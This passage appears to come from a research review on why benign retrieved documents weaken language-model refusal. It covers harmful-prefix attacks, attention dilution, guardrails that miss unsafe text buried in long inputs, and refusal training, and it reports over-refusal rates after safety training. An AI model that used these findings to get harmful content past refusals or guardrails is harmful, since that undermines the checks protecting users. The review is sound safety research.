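Recovery training helps a great deal, but much of its protection wears off when the harmful start is long. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested longer harmful starts on models including a version of Gemma-2-9B that had gone through recovery training. After 500 harmful tokens, that version refused between 47% and 61% of the time, depending on the test set, while the ordinary version refused at most 1.3% of the time. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) combines recovery examples with random removal of the refusal direction during training, so the model has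 to learn to refuse without it.

It is unclear how well any of this would carry over to prompts with documents. The training examples start with harmful text, which gives the model something to react to. "Based on the documents" is a harmless phrase that begins many good answers, so a model should not learn to refuse after it. The model could begin to recover only once the response itself became harmful. That point may be hard to detect in some of the responses An and colleagues describe, where the model put innocent facts to a harmful use.

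### Checking again partway through

Zhang and colleagues found that even strong models quickly stop refusing when their answer already begins with harmful text. After 25 tokens of such text, refusal rates in most of the models they tested fell from nearly 100% to below 10%. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell more slowly, but it was below 25% after 100 tokens.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy requires no training. In safety training, the refusal always comes straight after the marker tokens that open the model's turn. When they inserted these markers again in the middle of a response, the model often refused, as if it were starting a new one. Their software makes a side copy of the response at regular intervals, for example every 100 tokens, inserts the markers and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If those tokens contain a refusal, the software stops the response. Otherwise, it discards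 the copy and lets the original response continue. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate returned to over 95%, even after 500 harmful tokens.

A variant applies a simple linear classifier to the activations at the inserted markers instead of generating extra text. The classifier separated harmful from harmless conversations with more than 99.5% accuracy, but did much worse on the activations of the last ordinary token. The model therefore still has information about harm while it writes a harmful answer, but this information seems to lead to refusal mainly at the position where the model learned to refuse.

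In a RAG prompt, those markers come after the documents and the question. A model that answers a harmful question has already passed them once without refusing, so position alone does not explain the missing refusal. A second check might still work because it can also use the response so far. Zhang and colleagues found that harmful and harmless conversations were hard to tell apart just after the prompt but became easier to distinguish as the response grew. Their test conversations did not include retrieved documents.

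### A refusal signal that drops just before the answer

Reasoning models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, so researchers can study what happens in the model before the first words of the answer. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, trained a linear classifier to predict from a model's activations whether it would refuse, and applied it to every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning.

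In models with poor safety records, the predicted chance of refusal rose, stayed high through most of the reasoning and then dropped abruptly over the last few tokens, which are fixed tokens that close the reasoning and lead into the answer. Models with better records, such as Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop. When Yin and colleagues cut the reasoning short, the drop shrank and the models refused more often.

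They traced the drop to a small number of attention heads, the separate units that carry out attention within each layer. Disabling 3% of the heads brought the rate of harmful answers below 10% in the poorly performing models. They also fine-tuned on the training examples with the largest drops, which improved safety by a similar amount with 1.7% of the usual safety data.

The classifier, like the refusal direction, comes from comparing refused harmful requests with answered harmless ones. The high level during the reasoning may therefore reflect recognition of harm more than an intention to refuse. The experiment on attention heads is stronger evidence because it changed what the models did.

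This result suggests one way that added documents could change the opening of an answer. The refusal signal may be present, but some attention heads may override it just before the first word of the answer by bringing in competing information from earlier text. Yin and colleagues did not put documents in the prompt, so it is unknown whether the same heads would respond to them.

### Replacing the stock opening

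Two recent methods change what the model learns to write first. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split each refusal in a safety dataset into a stock statement ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and the reason that follows. They then trained base models on both parts or on one part alone.

With both parts, Llama-3.1-8B answered 39% of a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to shoot a good photo. With reasons alone, it answered 71%, while its compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one test set and rose from 2% to 6% on another. On four sets of harder harmful prompts, the two versions were almost equally safe.

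The stock statement also made the model's first token more predictable and made refusal depend more on single alarming words. A neutral opening had a similar effect. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before every reason, the model answered only 44% of the harmless questions. Any uniform opening apparently leads a model to link that opening to superficial features of the request. If refusal depends on such features, text that changes them might disrupt it, though Kim and Kim did not test this with documents.

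Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShallowDefend*, accept that a few early tokens control the rest of the answer, and put a safety decision there. Their model first writes a short assessment of what the user wants and whether it could cause harm, then a decision such as "comply" or "refuse", and then the reply. In one version, reinforcement learning rewards the model when the decision matches the known nature of the conversation.

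Ma and colleagues tested this on conversations in which a user works towards a harmful request over several turns. With the training, Llama-3.1-8B's average rate of safe responses rose from 59.9% to 90.4%. Asking for the assessment and decision without the training gave only 66.3%. The trained model also refused more harmless questions, with refusals rising from 10.0% to 20.4% on one test set and from 30.0% to 54.4% on another.

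The divergence between the trained and untrained models shows where the training acted. It was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and faded during the reply. The decision also mattered more to safety than the assessment. Removing the decision line while keeping the assessment reduced safety more than any other change tested. Inserting "refuse" into the decision made even untrained models reply safely every time.

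With this format, the model could no longer begin with "Based on the documents", because it would write the assessment first. That might protect refusal in a RAG system. But the model would still read the documents before writing the assessment, so anything that weakens its judgement of the request could also weaken the assessment. Ma and colleagues' conversations contained no retrieved documents.

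### The missing measurements

No one appears to have published a test of whether deeper alignment restores refusal when a prompt contains benign documents, or to have directly measured the probability that a model's answer to a RAG prompt opens with a refusal. The argument that shallow alignment explains the effect of documents therefore rests on analogy with harmful starts and harmless fine-tuning.

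The tests would be fairly easy to run. Llama-2-7B became less safe when An and colleagues added harmless paragraphs, and Qi and colleagues applied recovery training to the chat version of the same model. Running the retrained model on the same questions and paragraphs would show whether the rise in unsafe answers shrinks. Researchers could also record the probability of "I cannot" and similar openings with and without the paragraphs, and then supply a refusal opening in the RAG prompt. If the model completed the refusal, the documents would have acted mainly on the opening. If it apologised and then answered anyway, they would have changed something later in the response.

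Existing results rule out shallow alignment as the whole explanation. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 was among the models whose refusal rates fell sharply after a short harmful start. Yet Indira Saravanan and Fraser found that adding on-topic articles without the answer did not make Llama-3.1-8B less safe than it was with no documents. A model with shallow alignment can still keep refusing when harmless documents are added, as long as they do not change how its answer begins.

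## Does the harmful request get lost among the documents?

Documents might change how an answer begins by drawing the model's attention away from the request. If this attention dilution weakens refusal, adding a few paragraphs should have little effect, while making the prompt very long should have a large one.

### How a model divides its attention

To compute attention from one token, a model gives a score to that token and to each earlier one. It raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides the result by the total over all these tokens. The weight on token *j* is therefore

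*w*(*j*) = exp(*s*(*j*)) / Σ exp(*s*(*i*))

where *s*(*j*) is the score of token *j* and the sum runs over every token in view.

Suppose a harmful request has *m* tokens and the documents have *n*. Every document token has the score *s*, and every request token has the higher score *s* + *d*, so *d* is the request's score advantage. The request adds *m*·exp(*s* + *d*) to the total, and the documents add *n*·exp(*s*). The factor exp(*s*) cancels, which leaves

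share of the request = *m*·exp(*d*) / (*m*·exp(*d*) + *n*)

If a request has 30 tokens and a score advantage of 3, each of its tokens gets about 20 times as much attention as a document token, because exp(3) is about 20. The whole request therefore gets about as much attention as 600 document tokens. This is about 45% of the total attention when the documents contain 750 tokens, and about 2% when they contain 30,000. The table shows results for other lengths and score advantages.

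| Document tokens | *d* = 2 | *d* = 3 | *d* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 47% | 71% | 99.7% |
| 750 | 23% | 45% | 99% |
| 1,250 | 15% | 33% | 99% |
| 30,000 | 0.7% | 2% | 75% |

At about four characters per token, the five paragraphs that An and colleagues added come to at least 1,250 tokens. The first paragraph takes more attention away from the request than any later one. The request's share of attention also depends exponentially on its score advantage. With an advantage of 8, 30,000 document tokens receive only a quarter of the attention.

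The request needs an advantage equal to the natural logarithm of *n*/*m* to keep half of the attention. This advantage is 3.2 for 750 document tokens and 6.9 for 30,000. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) proves more generally that the advantage must grow with the logarithm of the prompt's length to guarantee a fixed share in the worst case. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes models' trouble searching very large sets of documents to this dilution. One remedy it considers is multiplying all scores by the logarithm of the number of documents, which widens the gaps between scores as the set grows.

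Real models are more complicated than the formula. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, each with its own scores, and many of them put much of their weight on the fixed tokens at the start of the prompt. Even if the request gets a small share of attention on average, the harm signal could still be strong, because a few heads that focus on the request could carry it by themselves.

### Which text competes for attention?

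The dilution to expect from documents depends on the score advantage, which Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) measured in a question-answering model in *The First Drop of Ink*. They hid a passage containing the answer among other passages, up to a total of about 128,000 tokens. Some of the other passages just repeated a few filler sentences. Others were Wikipedia passages found by a keyword search for the question, excluding any that contained the answer. The Wikipedia passages resemble the on-topic documents in the refusal experiments.

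In the small set of Llama-3.1-8B heads that attend most to the answer, the answer passage had an attention advantage of about 7 to 10 over the filler but only 2 to 3 over the on-topic passages. The average gap of 5.83 between the on-topic passages and the filler means that one on-topic token drew as much attention as about 340 filler tokens.

Accuracy fell most with the first on-topic passages, as the formula predicts. When Gao and colleagues replaced filler with on-topic passages in a prompt of fixed length, the first 10% caused 58% of the total drop in accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B on one set of questions. Once a prompt contained many on-topic passages, its length mattered more than its exact mix. Cutting it from 131,000 to 47,000 tokens raised accuracy by about the same amount whether they removed mostly on-topic passages or mostly random ones.

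If a harmful request has the same advantages, the last column of the table applies to repetitive filler and the first two apply to on-topic documents. A single on-topic paragraph could then receive between a third and a half of the attention. But a question at the end of the prompt may have a larger advantage than a passage in the middle, and Gao and colleagues did not measure that.

A second experiment suggests that sharing a subject is not enough to compete. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, hid a statement giving a secret code for an item, such as a river, in longer text and asked small models for the code. Qwen2.5-1.5B answered correctly at least 96% of the time when the surrounding text was neutral, even at 32,000 tokens. When similar statements replaced the neutral text, its accuracy fell to 11–21% at 8,000 tokens and beyond.

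Statements that gave a different code for the same item caused nearly all of the drop in accuracy. In prompts of up to 2,048 tokens without such statements, all five models stayed at least 97% accurate. A harmless document contains nothing that competes with the user's request, so on this evidence, adding one might have very little effect on the model's ability to find the request. On-topic passages may have hurt accuracy more in Gao and colleagues' experiment because they contain plausible wrong answers, which compete with the right one.

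Liu also found that attention predicts failure much better than length does. The attention left on the correct statement explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how much probability the model lost on the right answer, while length explained at most 8%. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until about half the original attention was gone, then rose steeply. Liu did not change the attention directly, so this is a correlation. If refusal has a similar threshold, documents would turn refusal into compliance only for requests whose harm signal is already close to that threshold, which would fit the partial loss that An and colleagues measured.

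### Guardrails miss harmful text in long inputs

The fullest test of dilution on harmful text, *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026), gave 15 guardrails inputs of 256 to 32,768 words. Each input contained one text from existing safety test sets, labelled safe or unsafe, surrounded by Wikipedia passages. Chen and colleagues first discarded every passage that any of several guardrails labelled unsafe. They then measured unsafe recall, the share of unsafe texts that a guardrail labels unsafe.

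A longer input is harder both because the unsafe text makes up a smaller part of it and because of the length itself. To separate these effects, Chen and colleagues built a second set of inputs by repeating the unsafe text until it reached the same length.

| Rest of the input | Unsafe recall at 256 words | Unsafe recall at 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless filler | 76% | 25% |
| More copies of the unsafe text | 85% | 68% |

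Length itself therefore lowered unsafe recall by about 18 points, and filler lowered it by about 51. This comparison may understate the effect of length, because repetition gives a guardrail many chances to detect the same text. Recall on safe texts fell by only 1.3 points on average, so the guardrails mostly erred by labelling unsafe inputs safe. When the filler was chat logs, computer code or Chinese text instead of Wikipedia, unsafe recall still fell by 33 to 41 points over the same range in six of the guardrails.

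The average hides large differences between guardrails, as these five examples show.

| Guardrail | 256 words | 1,024 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 86.4% | 76.3% | 13.7% | 0.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66.1% | 37.7% | 25.9% | 14.5% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 41.5% | 21.6% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9% | 89.2% | 87.0% | 50.3% |
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7% | 81.6% | 81.3% | 68.9% |

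WildGuard's collapse is partly due to outputs that couldn't be read as verdicts. These made up 40% of its outputs at the longest setting, and Chen and colleagues counted them as wrong. Still, some guardrails lost a good deal of recall by 1,024 words, about the length of five retrieved paragraphs. Indira Saravanan and Fraser used judges from the first three families in the table. A judge that reads the documents along with the response could miss harm it would catch in the response alone.

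### What happens inside the guardrails

Chen and colleagues then measured how much attention the last token before the verdict gave to the unsafe text in six guardrails. As the input grew from 256 to 32,768 words, this attention fell to between a third and a fifth of its original value. The attention did not fall when the input was filled with copies of the unsafe text.

The input grew 128-fold in this comparison, far more than attention fell. The formula gives such a slow decline only if the unsafe text scores well above the filler, at least in the heads that matter most. The verdict still weakened in all six guardrails, with the gap between the model's scores for "unsafe" and "safe" shrinking as the filler grew. Attention, this gap and recall rose and fell together even after Chen and colleagues adjusted for length.

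They also intervened directly, on inputs of 8,192 words or more. In the first test they hid parts of the input from the guardrail's attention:

- With the whole input visible, unsafe recall was 47.8%.
- With only the unsafe text and the fixed parts of the prompt visible, it rose to 70.2%.
- With an equal amount of filler visible in place of the unsafe text, it fell to 24.0%.

The last figure is oddly high. A guardrail with no access to unsafe text should flag almost nothing, so some of the original 47.8% may have been flagged correctly only by chance. The second figure may be too low, because hiding text can disrupt a model. When Liu hid neutral filler from Qwen2.5-1.5B but kept its place in the prompt, accuracy at 32,000 tokens fell by 46 points, although the same filler did not lower accuracy when it was visible.

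In the second test, Chen and colleagues amplified attention to the unsafe text in 5% of the heads, chosen for how strongly and consistently they favoured unsafe text over filler. In each guardrail, the top 5% of heads supplied between 28% and 52% of all the attention on the unsafe text. Multiplying the chosen heads' attention to the unsafe text by two, four and eight raised recall by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points. The same change in randomly chosen heads slightly lowered recall.

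This is causal evidence that attention to the unsafe text affects the verdict, but the effect is modest. Even the eightfold increase recovered less than a third as much as hiding the filler did, so much of the damage must arise in other heads or at earlier tokens.

Recall was 1.7 to 4.5 points higher at every length when the filler was on the same subject as the unsafe text than when it was random. If Gao and colleagues' measurements carry over, the opposite would be expected, because related filler should compete harder for attention. Chen and colleagues suggest that related text keeps the idea of risk active in the model. On this evidence, on-topic documents should make a harmful question slightly easier to recognise than off-topic documents do, which would not explain why Qwen-2.5-7B gave more unsafe responses with on-topic articles.

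Splitting the input largely solved the problem for guardrails. Chen and colleagues cut each input into segments of 64 to 512 words, checked every segment and flagged the whole input if any segment looked unsafe. They tuned the segment length to each guardrail and input length. On a 100-point score that penalises both misses and false alarms, the six guardrails scored 83 on the shortest inputs and 40 on the longest without splitting. With splitting, they scored 85 and 79, but false alarms on safe texts rose from 17% to 29%. A RAG system could avoid much of this increase by having a guardrail check only the user's question, which the system's software can identify within the prompt.

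### From guardrails to chat models

Unlike a guardrail, which only classifies text, a chat model has to read a question to answer it. When Llama-3-8B gives a harmful answer that addresses the user's question, the request has not been lost. Dilution could explain such an answer only if the attention left on the request were enough to convey what the user wants but too little to trigger a refusal. This is a narrower claim than that the request disappears among the documents, but it is possible. Rodríguez and colleagues found that models with tools needed a much stronger harm signal before they refused, so the threshold for refusing a request can differ from the threshold for understanding it.

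The question's position should also keep it from getting lost. In An and colleagues' prompts, the question comes after the documents, just before the response. Chen and colleagues found that guardrails detected an unsafe prompt more easily at either end of the input than in the middle. The difference was 7 points at 256 words and 31 points at 16,384. The advantage of the final position mostly disappeared at 32,768 words, where recall for unsafe text at the end fell from 55% to 31%, but few RAG prompts with five paragraphs are close to that length.

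Another comparison suggests that chat models might be more susceptible to dilution than guardrails are. Developers build guardrails by fine-tuning general models, including chat models such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Chen and colleagues gave the same inputs to six guardrails and the original models they were built from. Fine-tuning had mostly strengthened attention heads that already picked out the unsafe text. At 32,768 words, the most focused heads in each guardrail gave the unsafe text 1.8 to 5.3 times as much attention as those in its original model. The original models don't classify inputs as safe or unsafe, so the comparison doesn't show whether weaker attention would make a chat model refuse less often.

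### Can chat models still find harmful text?

In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) tested chat models on a task closer to what a guardrail does. They gave Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B numbered lists of sentences from social media and Wikipedia comments, and asked them to identify the toxic, offensive or hateful ones by number. In one experiment, they kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones, making lists of up to 200 sentences. The models found a smaller share of the harmful sentences as the list grew.

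The models also made more false accusations relative to correct ones. This increase is less informative, because adding harmless sentences creates more opportunities for false accusations even if a model's judgement stays the same.

The models estimated the amount of harm well when they were given sentences in a list. Llama-3-8B had labelled 71% of the sentences in a hate-speech collection hateful when given them one at a time, although only 38% were. Given a list, it flagged roughly the right number but often chose the wrong sentences. Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest that a model can infer from a list how many harmful sentences to expect, but lacks enough evidence or attention to identify them.

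So dilution can make a model worse at locating harm while leaving it able to estimate how much there is overall. This could reduce refusals, because a prompt with one harmful question and five harmless paragraphs is mostly harmless, and a model that responds to the overall proportion would be less likely to refuse it. However, refusal training gives no obvious reason for a model to respond to the proportion, and these lists of unrelated sentences contained insults and abuse rather than requests for help.

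The position results also disagree with those for guardrails. Llama-3-8B was best at finding harmful sentences near the beginning of the list and worst near the end. If the same pattern held for RAG prompts, the model would be more likely to miss a harmful question at the end, but the tasks are too different to say which pattern applies to RAG prompts.

### Explicit requests in prompts of up to 64,000 tokens

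Added text reduces refusal much less than the guardrail results might suggest. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* compared harmful requests that a model has to infer with the same requests stated in full, each surrounded by text from books. For 100 requests stated in full, the average share of safe responses across 15 models was 100% with no added text, 96% with 16,000 tokens and 95% with 64,000.

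Most of the small decline came from one model. Gemini-3-flash gave safe responses to 72% of the explicit requests at 16,000 tokens and 55% at 64,000. Nine of the other models still gave safe responses at least 98% of the time at the longest setting, and none of the rest fell below 91%. With an advantage of 3, a 30-token request would have less than 1% of the attention in a 64,000-token prompt. Either the real advantage is far larger, or a tiny share of attention is enough to trigger refusal in most of these models.

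Two features of the experiment may make the models look safer than they are. The automated judge scored harm from one to five and counted only a five as unsafe, so partly harmful answers passed as safe. The harmful request was also placed at a random point in the text, where it is easier to overlook than at the end of the prompt. Some models may have missed it, and so appeared safe without refusing. When GPT-oss-20b received harmless requests in the same form, it found 95% of them with no added text but only 75% with 64,000 tokens.

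The loss of safe responses was much bigger when the models had to infer the request. The average share of safe responses was 55% before any text was added, 43% with 16,000 tokens and 42% with 64,000. Most of the loss was therefore present before any text was added, and going from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens lowered the average by only one percentage point.

On the simplest kind of inference, GPT-oss-120b fell from 91% to 67% and then 44%, while Qwen3-next-80b rose from 57% to 69%. Dilution should push every model in the same direction, so it cannot explain both changes.

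Added text reduced GPT-oss-120b's safe responses less when the model reasoned more before answering. With little reasoning, its share of safe responses to inferred requests fell from 72% with no added text to 12% with 64,000 tokens. With a lot of reasoning, it fell from 92% to 63%. Reasoning could counter dilution by restating the request close to the answer. According to *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, this only helps if some step of the reasoning first gives the original text enough attention.

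A model's written reasoning gives some evidence of whether it noticed the harm, though it is an imperfect record of what the model computes. At 16,000 tokens and with little reasoning, GPT-oss-20b pieced the aim together without recognising it as harmful in 73% of its responses to inferred requests. With a lot of reasoning, it did so in only 13%.

### Is harm still registered inside the model?

Measuring the model's activations is a more direct test of dilution. If dilution occurs, the signal that separates harmful from harmless requests should weaken as documents are added to the prompt.

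Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, trained a linear classifier to detect harmful prompts from the activations of Falcon-Mamba-7B. The classifier still detected them after 256 more sentences had followed the request. Falcon-Mamba has no attention and instead carries information forward in an internal state that it updates as it processes text, so this result cannot test attention dilution. It does show that a harm signal can persist through a lot of added text in such a model.

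There are hints of both answers in research on deliberate attacks. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) reports that the refusal signal weakens as harmless text gets longer. Yin, Han and Li (2026) found in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* that signals of harm can persist inside a model even when it fails to refuse. Both findings can hold because, as Zhao and colleagues showed, recognising harm and deciding to refuse are separate in the activations. Both come from prompts designed to defeat refusal, and ordinary documents may have a different effect.

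A similar split appears in models that received no added text. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) found that models that pass their activations through the same layers several times refuse less when they run fewer passes. After a single pass, a classifier could already separate harmful from harmless prompts, scoring between 0.96 and 0.98 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The refusal direction took longer to settle, and the model in which it settled earliest lost the least refusal. A model can therefore hold the information that a request is harmful before it is in the form that produces a refusal.

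A useful experiment on RAG prompts would keep the question fixed, add more and more documents, and measure the harm and refusal signals separately at the end of the question and at the closing markers. If dilution is the cause, attention from the closing markers to the question should fall first, and the harm signal at those markers should fall with it. To test whether this drop contributes to the fall in refusals, researchers could then use Chen and colleagues' amplification test. They would boost attention to the question in a few heads, leave the documents in place, and see whether refusals return.

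### Objections from short prompts

The strongest evidence against dilution comes from prompts of ordinary length. An and colleagues found that a single paragraph noticeably changes behaviour. A paragraph of 1,000 characters is only about 250 tokens, so a request with a score advantage of 3 would still have 71% of the attention. By Liu's threshold, a loss of that size should have almost no effect.

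Defenders of dilution can answer that the first added paragraph takes the most attention away from the request, and that an on-topic paragraph takes more than an unrelated one. With an advantage of 2, the request's share of attention falls to 47%, close to the point where Liu's model began to fail. Dilution could therefore explain the result for one document, but only if the advantage is small and the refusal mechanism is sensitive to moderate losses of attention.

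Off-topic documents pose a different problem for dilution, which in its simplest form depends only on the number of tokens. They made models safer in RAG-Safety-Bench, and Nawal and colleagues also found that relevance matters when they compared web pages. The usual reply is that these tests used short contexts, perhaps 2,000 tokens of off-topic text, where dilution should be mild anyway. Another is that if the request has a larger score advantage over off-topic text, that text should take little attention even when there is a lot of it.

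Both replies limit what dilution can explain. If short contexts are too short for dilution to matter, then dilution cannot explain the loss of refusal that An and colleagues found with five paragraphs. It could then explain a loss of refusal only in very long prompts, where most frontier models kept refusing explicit requests. In the agent padding study, length had no consistent effect on refusal.

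If on-topic text competes much harder for attention, it should weaken refusal in any model where the request has only a small advantage over it. Gao and colleagues measured an advantage of only 2 to 3 over on-topic passages in Llama-3.1-8B. The on-topic articles in Indira Saravanan and Fraser's printed example total roughly 8,500 tokens. Among that much text, a 30-token question with an advantage of 3 would keep about 7% of the attention, far less than it would keep among one or five short paragraphs. Yet on-topic articles did not raise Llama-3.1-8B's unsafe-response rate above its level without documents.

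In that experiment, refusals for lack of information may have hidden some drop in the model's real unwillingness to answer. If they didn't, either the question keeps much more attention than the answer passages did in Gao and colleagues' prompts, or Llama-3.1-8B can refuse even when the request gets a small fraction of its usual attention. In both cases, dilution from a few documents would have little effect on whether the model refuses.

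## Was safety training done on the wrong kind of prompt?

According to the training mismatch explanation, a model might detect that a request is harmful and still answer it because the prompt is unlike those used to train it to refuse. Unlike attention dilution, this explanation can apply to short prompts as well as long ones.

### Abilities that outrun refusal

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, called the problem "mismatched generalization". Pretraining data is far larger and more varied than safety training data, so a model picks up abilities that safety training never covers. When a prompt uses one of these abilities, the model can follow the prompt, but what it learned about refusing may not apply.

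Wei and colleagues supported this with attacks that put requests into forms the models could read but had probably never learned to refuse. They could not confirm what the models had learned to refuse because they could not inspect the training data of GPT-4 or Claude. They also warned that larger models could make the mismatch worse, since abilities grow with scale but safety training covers new kinds of prompt only if developers extend it.

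An and colleagues applied the same idea to documents. They suggest that a request to combine information from sources is "an instruction that does not match the safety training".

### Three possible gaps

The claim that developers trained refusal on short prompts can mean that the training prompts were short, that they contained no documents, or that none of them included a request to answer from sources. Each of these gaps would lead to a different pattern of failure.

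| What the training prompts lacked | Refusal should weaken when | Refusal should hold when |
|---|---|---|
| Length | the prompt contains any long text, even off-topic | the prompt contains one short document |
| Documents | the prompt contains any document, even a short off-topic one | a long prompt contains only the user's own words |
| Requests to answer from sources | the instruction asks for an answer from sources | the prompt contains documents but the instruction ignores them |

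A lack of long prompts in safety training cannot explain why a single paragraph changed behaviour in An and colleagues' experiment. The change could be due to a lack of prompts containing documents, but then off-topic documents should weaken refusal too. Indira Saravanan and Fraser saw no such effect, although refusals for lack of information may have hidden it. The third gap remains a possible explanation because both experiments always paired the documents with an instruction to use them.

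### What developers report about their training data

Developers publish little about the prompts they use to train refusal, and much of what they do publish concerns length. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), the Qwen team at Alibaba used only short instructions for reinforcement learning, even in a model built for long inputs, because reinforcement learning on long prompts takes a lot of computation and few scoring models can judge long-context answers well. The *Qwen2.5-1M Technical Report* (2025) says that preference training for a later set of long-context models was limited to 8,192 tokens per sample.

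A RAG prompt with five retrieved paragraphs would fit easily within that limit. But the limit applies to all the samples, and the ones that taught refusal may have been much shorter than the rest.

Meta went further with its Llama 3 models, which include Llama-3.1-8B. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes fine-tuning examples in which the model behaves safely even though the prompt contains demonstrations of unsafe behaviour. Meta also tested safety on questions about documents. This work may be why Llama-3.1-8B kept refusing when Indira Saravanan and Fraser added on-topic articles, while the earlier Llama-3-8B became less safe in An and colleagues' experiment. The two experiments used different questions and documents, so the comparison is only suggestive.

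### Harmful instructions with long documents

*LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng et al., 2025) tested 16 models on 1,543 harmful instructions, each paired with web documents on a related subject that averaged 5,424 words. Each model received every instruction once alone, once with the documents before it, and once with the documents after it. A model counted as safe on an instruction with documents only if its responses to both orderings were safe.

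That rule lowers the score even if documents have no effect. The last column of the table shows the safety rate expected from the rule alone if the two responses were independent. Responses to the same instruction usually agree more often than independent ones would, so the rule probably lowers the score less than this column shows.

| Model | Instruction alone | With documents | Expected from the stricter rule alone |
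|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9% | 77.7% | 80.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 76.8% | 88.4% |
| GPT-4o | 73.7% | 40.4% | 54.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.6% | 19.1% | 58.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.2% | 13.4% | 55.1% |

The rule could account for most of Claude 3.5 Haiku's drop but not for Llama-3.1-8B's. But not all of these documents were harmless. Annotators found them by searching for subjects such as fraud and terrorism, and some instructions asked the model to summarise or rewrite them. Part of the drop may therefore come from models repeating harmful material.

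Lu and colleagues ran a more informative test on 400 of the cases. They replaced the original documents with random words or off-topic documents, keeping the length the same. All four models were least safe with the original, on-topic documents, but the three kinds of text had similar effects on the two Llama-3.1 models. On-topic documents lowered Llama-3.1-8B's safety score by about 60 points in the full test, so if the 400 cases are typical, random words must have caused a large drop too.

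Another experiment varied the length of the on-topic text, adding the most relevant paragraphs first. Safety in the Llama-3.1 models kept falling as the text grew. In GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, safety dropped sharply with the first 500 words and then barely changed.

The Llama results would fit safety training that lacked long prompts. Training that lacked prompts with documents would fit the GPT-4o results, but so would an effect of the documents' subject. Developers train their models differently, so different gaps are plausible. But attention dilution would also make refusals decline steadily as prompts get longer. The Llama result is also hard to reconcile with the experiment in which off-topic articles made Llama-3.1-8B safer, although those articles were probably shorter and the prompt told the model to use only them.

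### Training on the same questions with and without documents

If the problem is that safety training lacks prompts with documents, adding them should help. *LongSafety* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a separate project from the other one of that name, provides 17,000 training examples that average 40,900 tokens and all end with a safe response. In most of the tasks, the documents are harmless and only the question is harmful or misleading. In the others, some or all of the text is harmful too.

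Their most useful comparison is with a version of the data that keeps the questions and responses but removes the long documents. They also tried two existing sets of short safety data, HH-RLHF and BeaverTails. They mixed each set in equal parts with general instruction data for long documents, then tested the models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about long texts. Each model's score is the share of questions for which it picked the safe and relevant response.

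| Safety data added | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| HH-RLHF | 44.7% | 52.3% |
| BeaverTails | 46.4% | 50.8% |
| New examples without documents | 50.4% | 59.1% |
| New examples with documents | 54.5% | 63.7% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that short safety data cannot replace long safety data. The documents did add four or five points, but nearly two thirds of the improvement remained without them. The choice of questions and responses therefore mattered more than the documents.

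Including documents in the safety training also greatly improved safety on short attack prompts without documents. Llama-3.1-8B's safety score on these prompts was 5.9% originally, 13.8% after training without documents and 33.7% after training with them. Qwen2.5-7B showed almost the same pattern. If the documents helped only by making the training prompts resemble the test prompts, they should have helped most on long texts. Instead, they seem to have strengthened refusal more generally.

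Length itself again seems to matter little. Huang and colleagues trained on examples of at most 32,000 tokens, but a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained without the general instruction data also gained 15 points at both 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. The original Qwen model scored about the same at all three lengths.

All six models that Huang and colleagues trained improved, by 4 to 26 points, when only the question was harmful, which is the case closest to benign context. However, the models only had to pick a safe option from a list, which is easier than writing a safe response. Scores on tests of general ability mostly held steady or rose after training, but those tests don't measure whether the models refused more harmless requests.

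### Training search agents

*SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) measured both actual responses and wrongful refusals in search agents, which decide whether to search, write their own queries and read the results before answering. Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful responses to 14.3% of 313 harmful instructions without documents, 27.3% when it worked as a search agent, and 51.0% when the software always added retrieved Wikipedia passages. All the prompts urged the model to help with whatever the user asked, which may have raised all three rates.

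Zhan and colleagues trained the agent by reinforcement learning on 79,168 factual questions and 12,204 harmful instructions. On the harmful instructions, they penalised harmful responses and gave a larger reward to safe responses that were also useful, such as those offering a legal alternative. They also gave a small additional reward for harmless search queries.

| Training of the search agent | Harmful responses | Searched on harmful instructions | Refused harmless requests |
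|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 27.3% | not reported | 5.4% |
| Factual questions only | 36.3% | 68.6% | 1.0% |
| Factual questions and safety | 0.2% | 4.9% | 12.1% |
| The same, without the reward for usefulness | 1.6% | 19.9% | 27.3% |

The last column comes from 300 harmless requests that sound harmful. Some of the responses counted as refusals offered a safe alternative. Accuracy on one standard set of factual questions was 54.9% both with and without the safety training.

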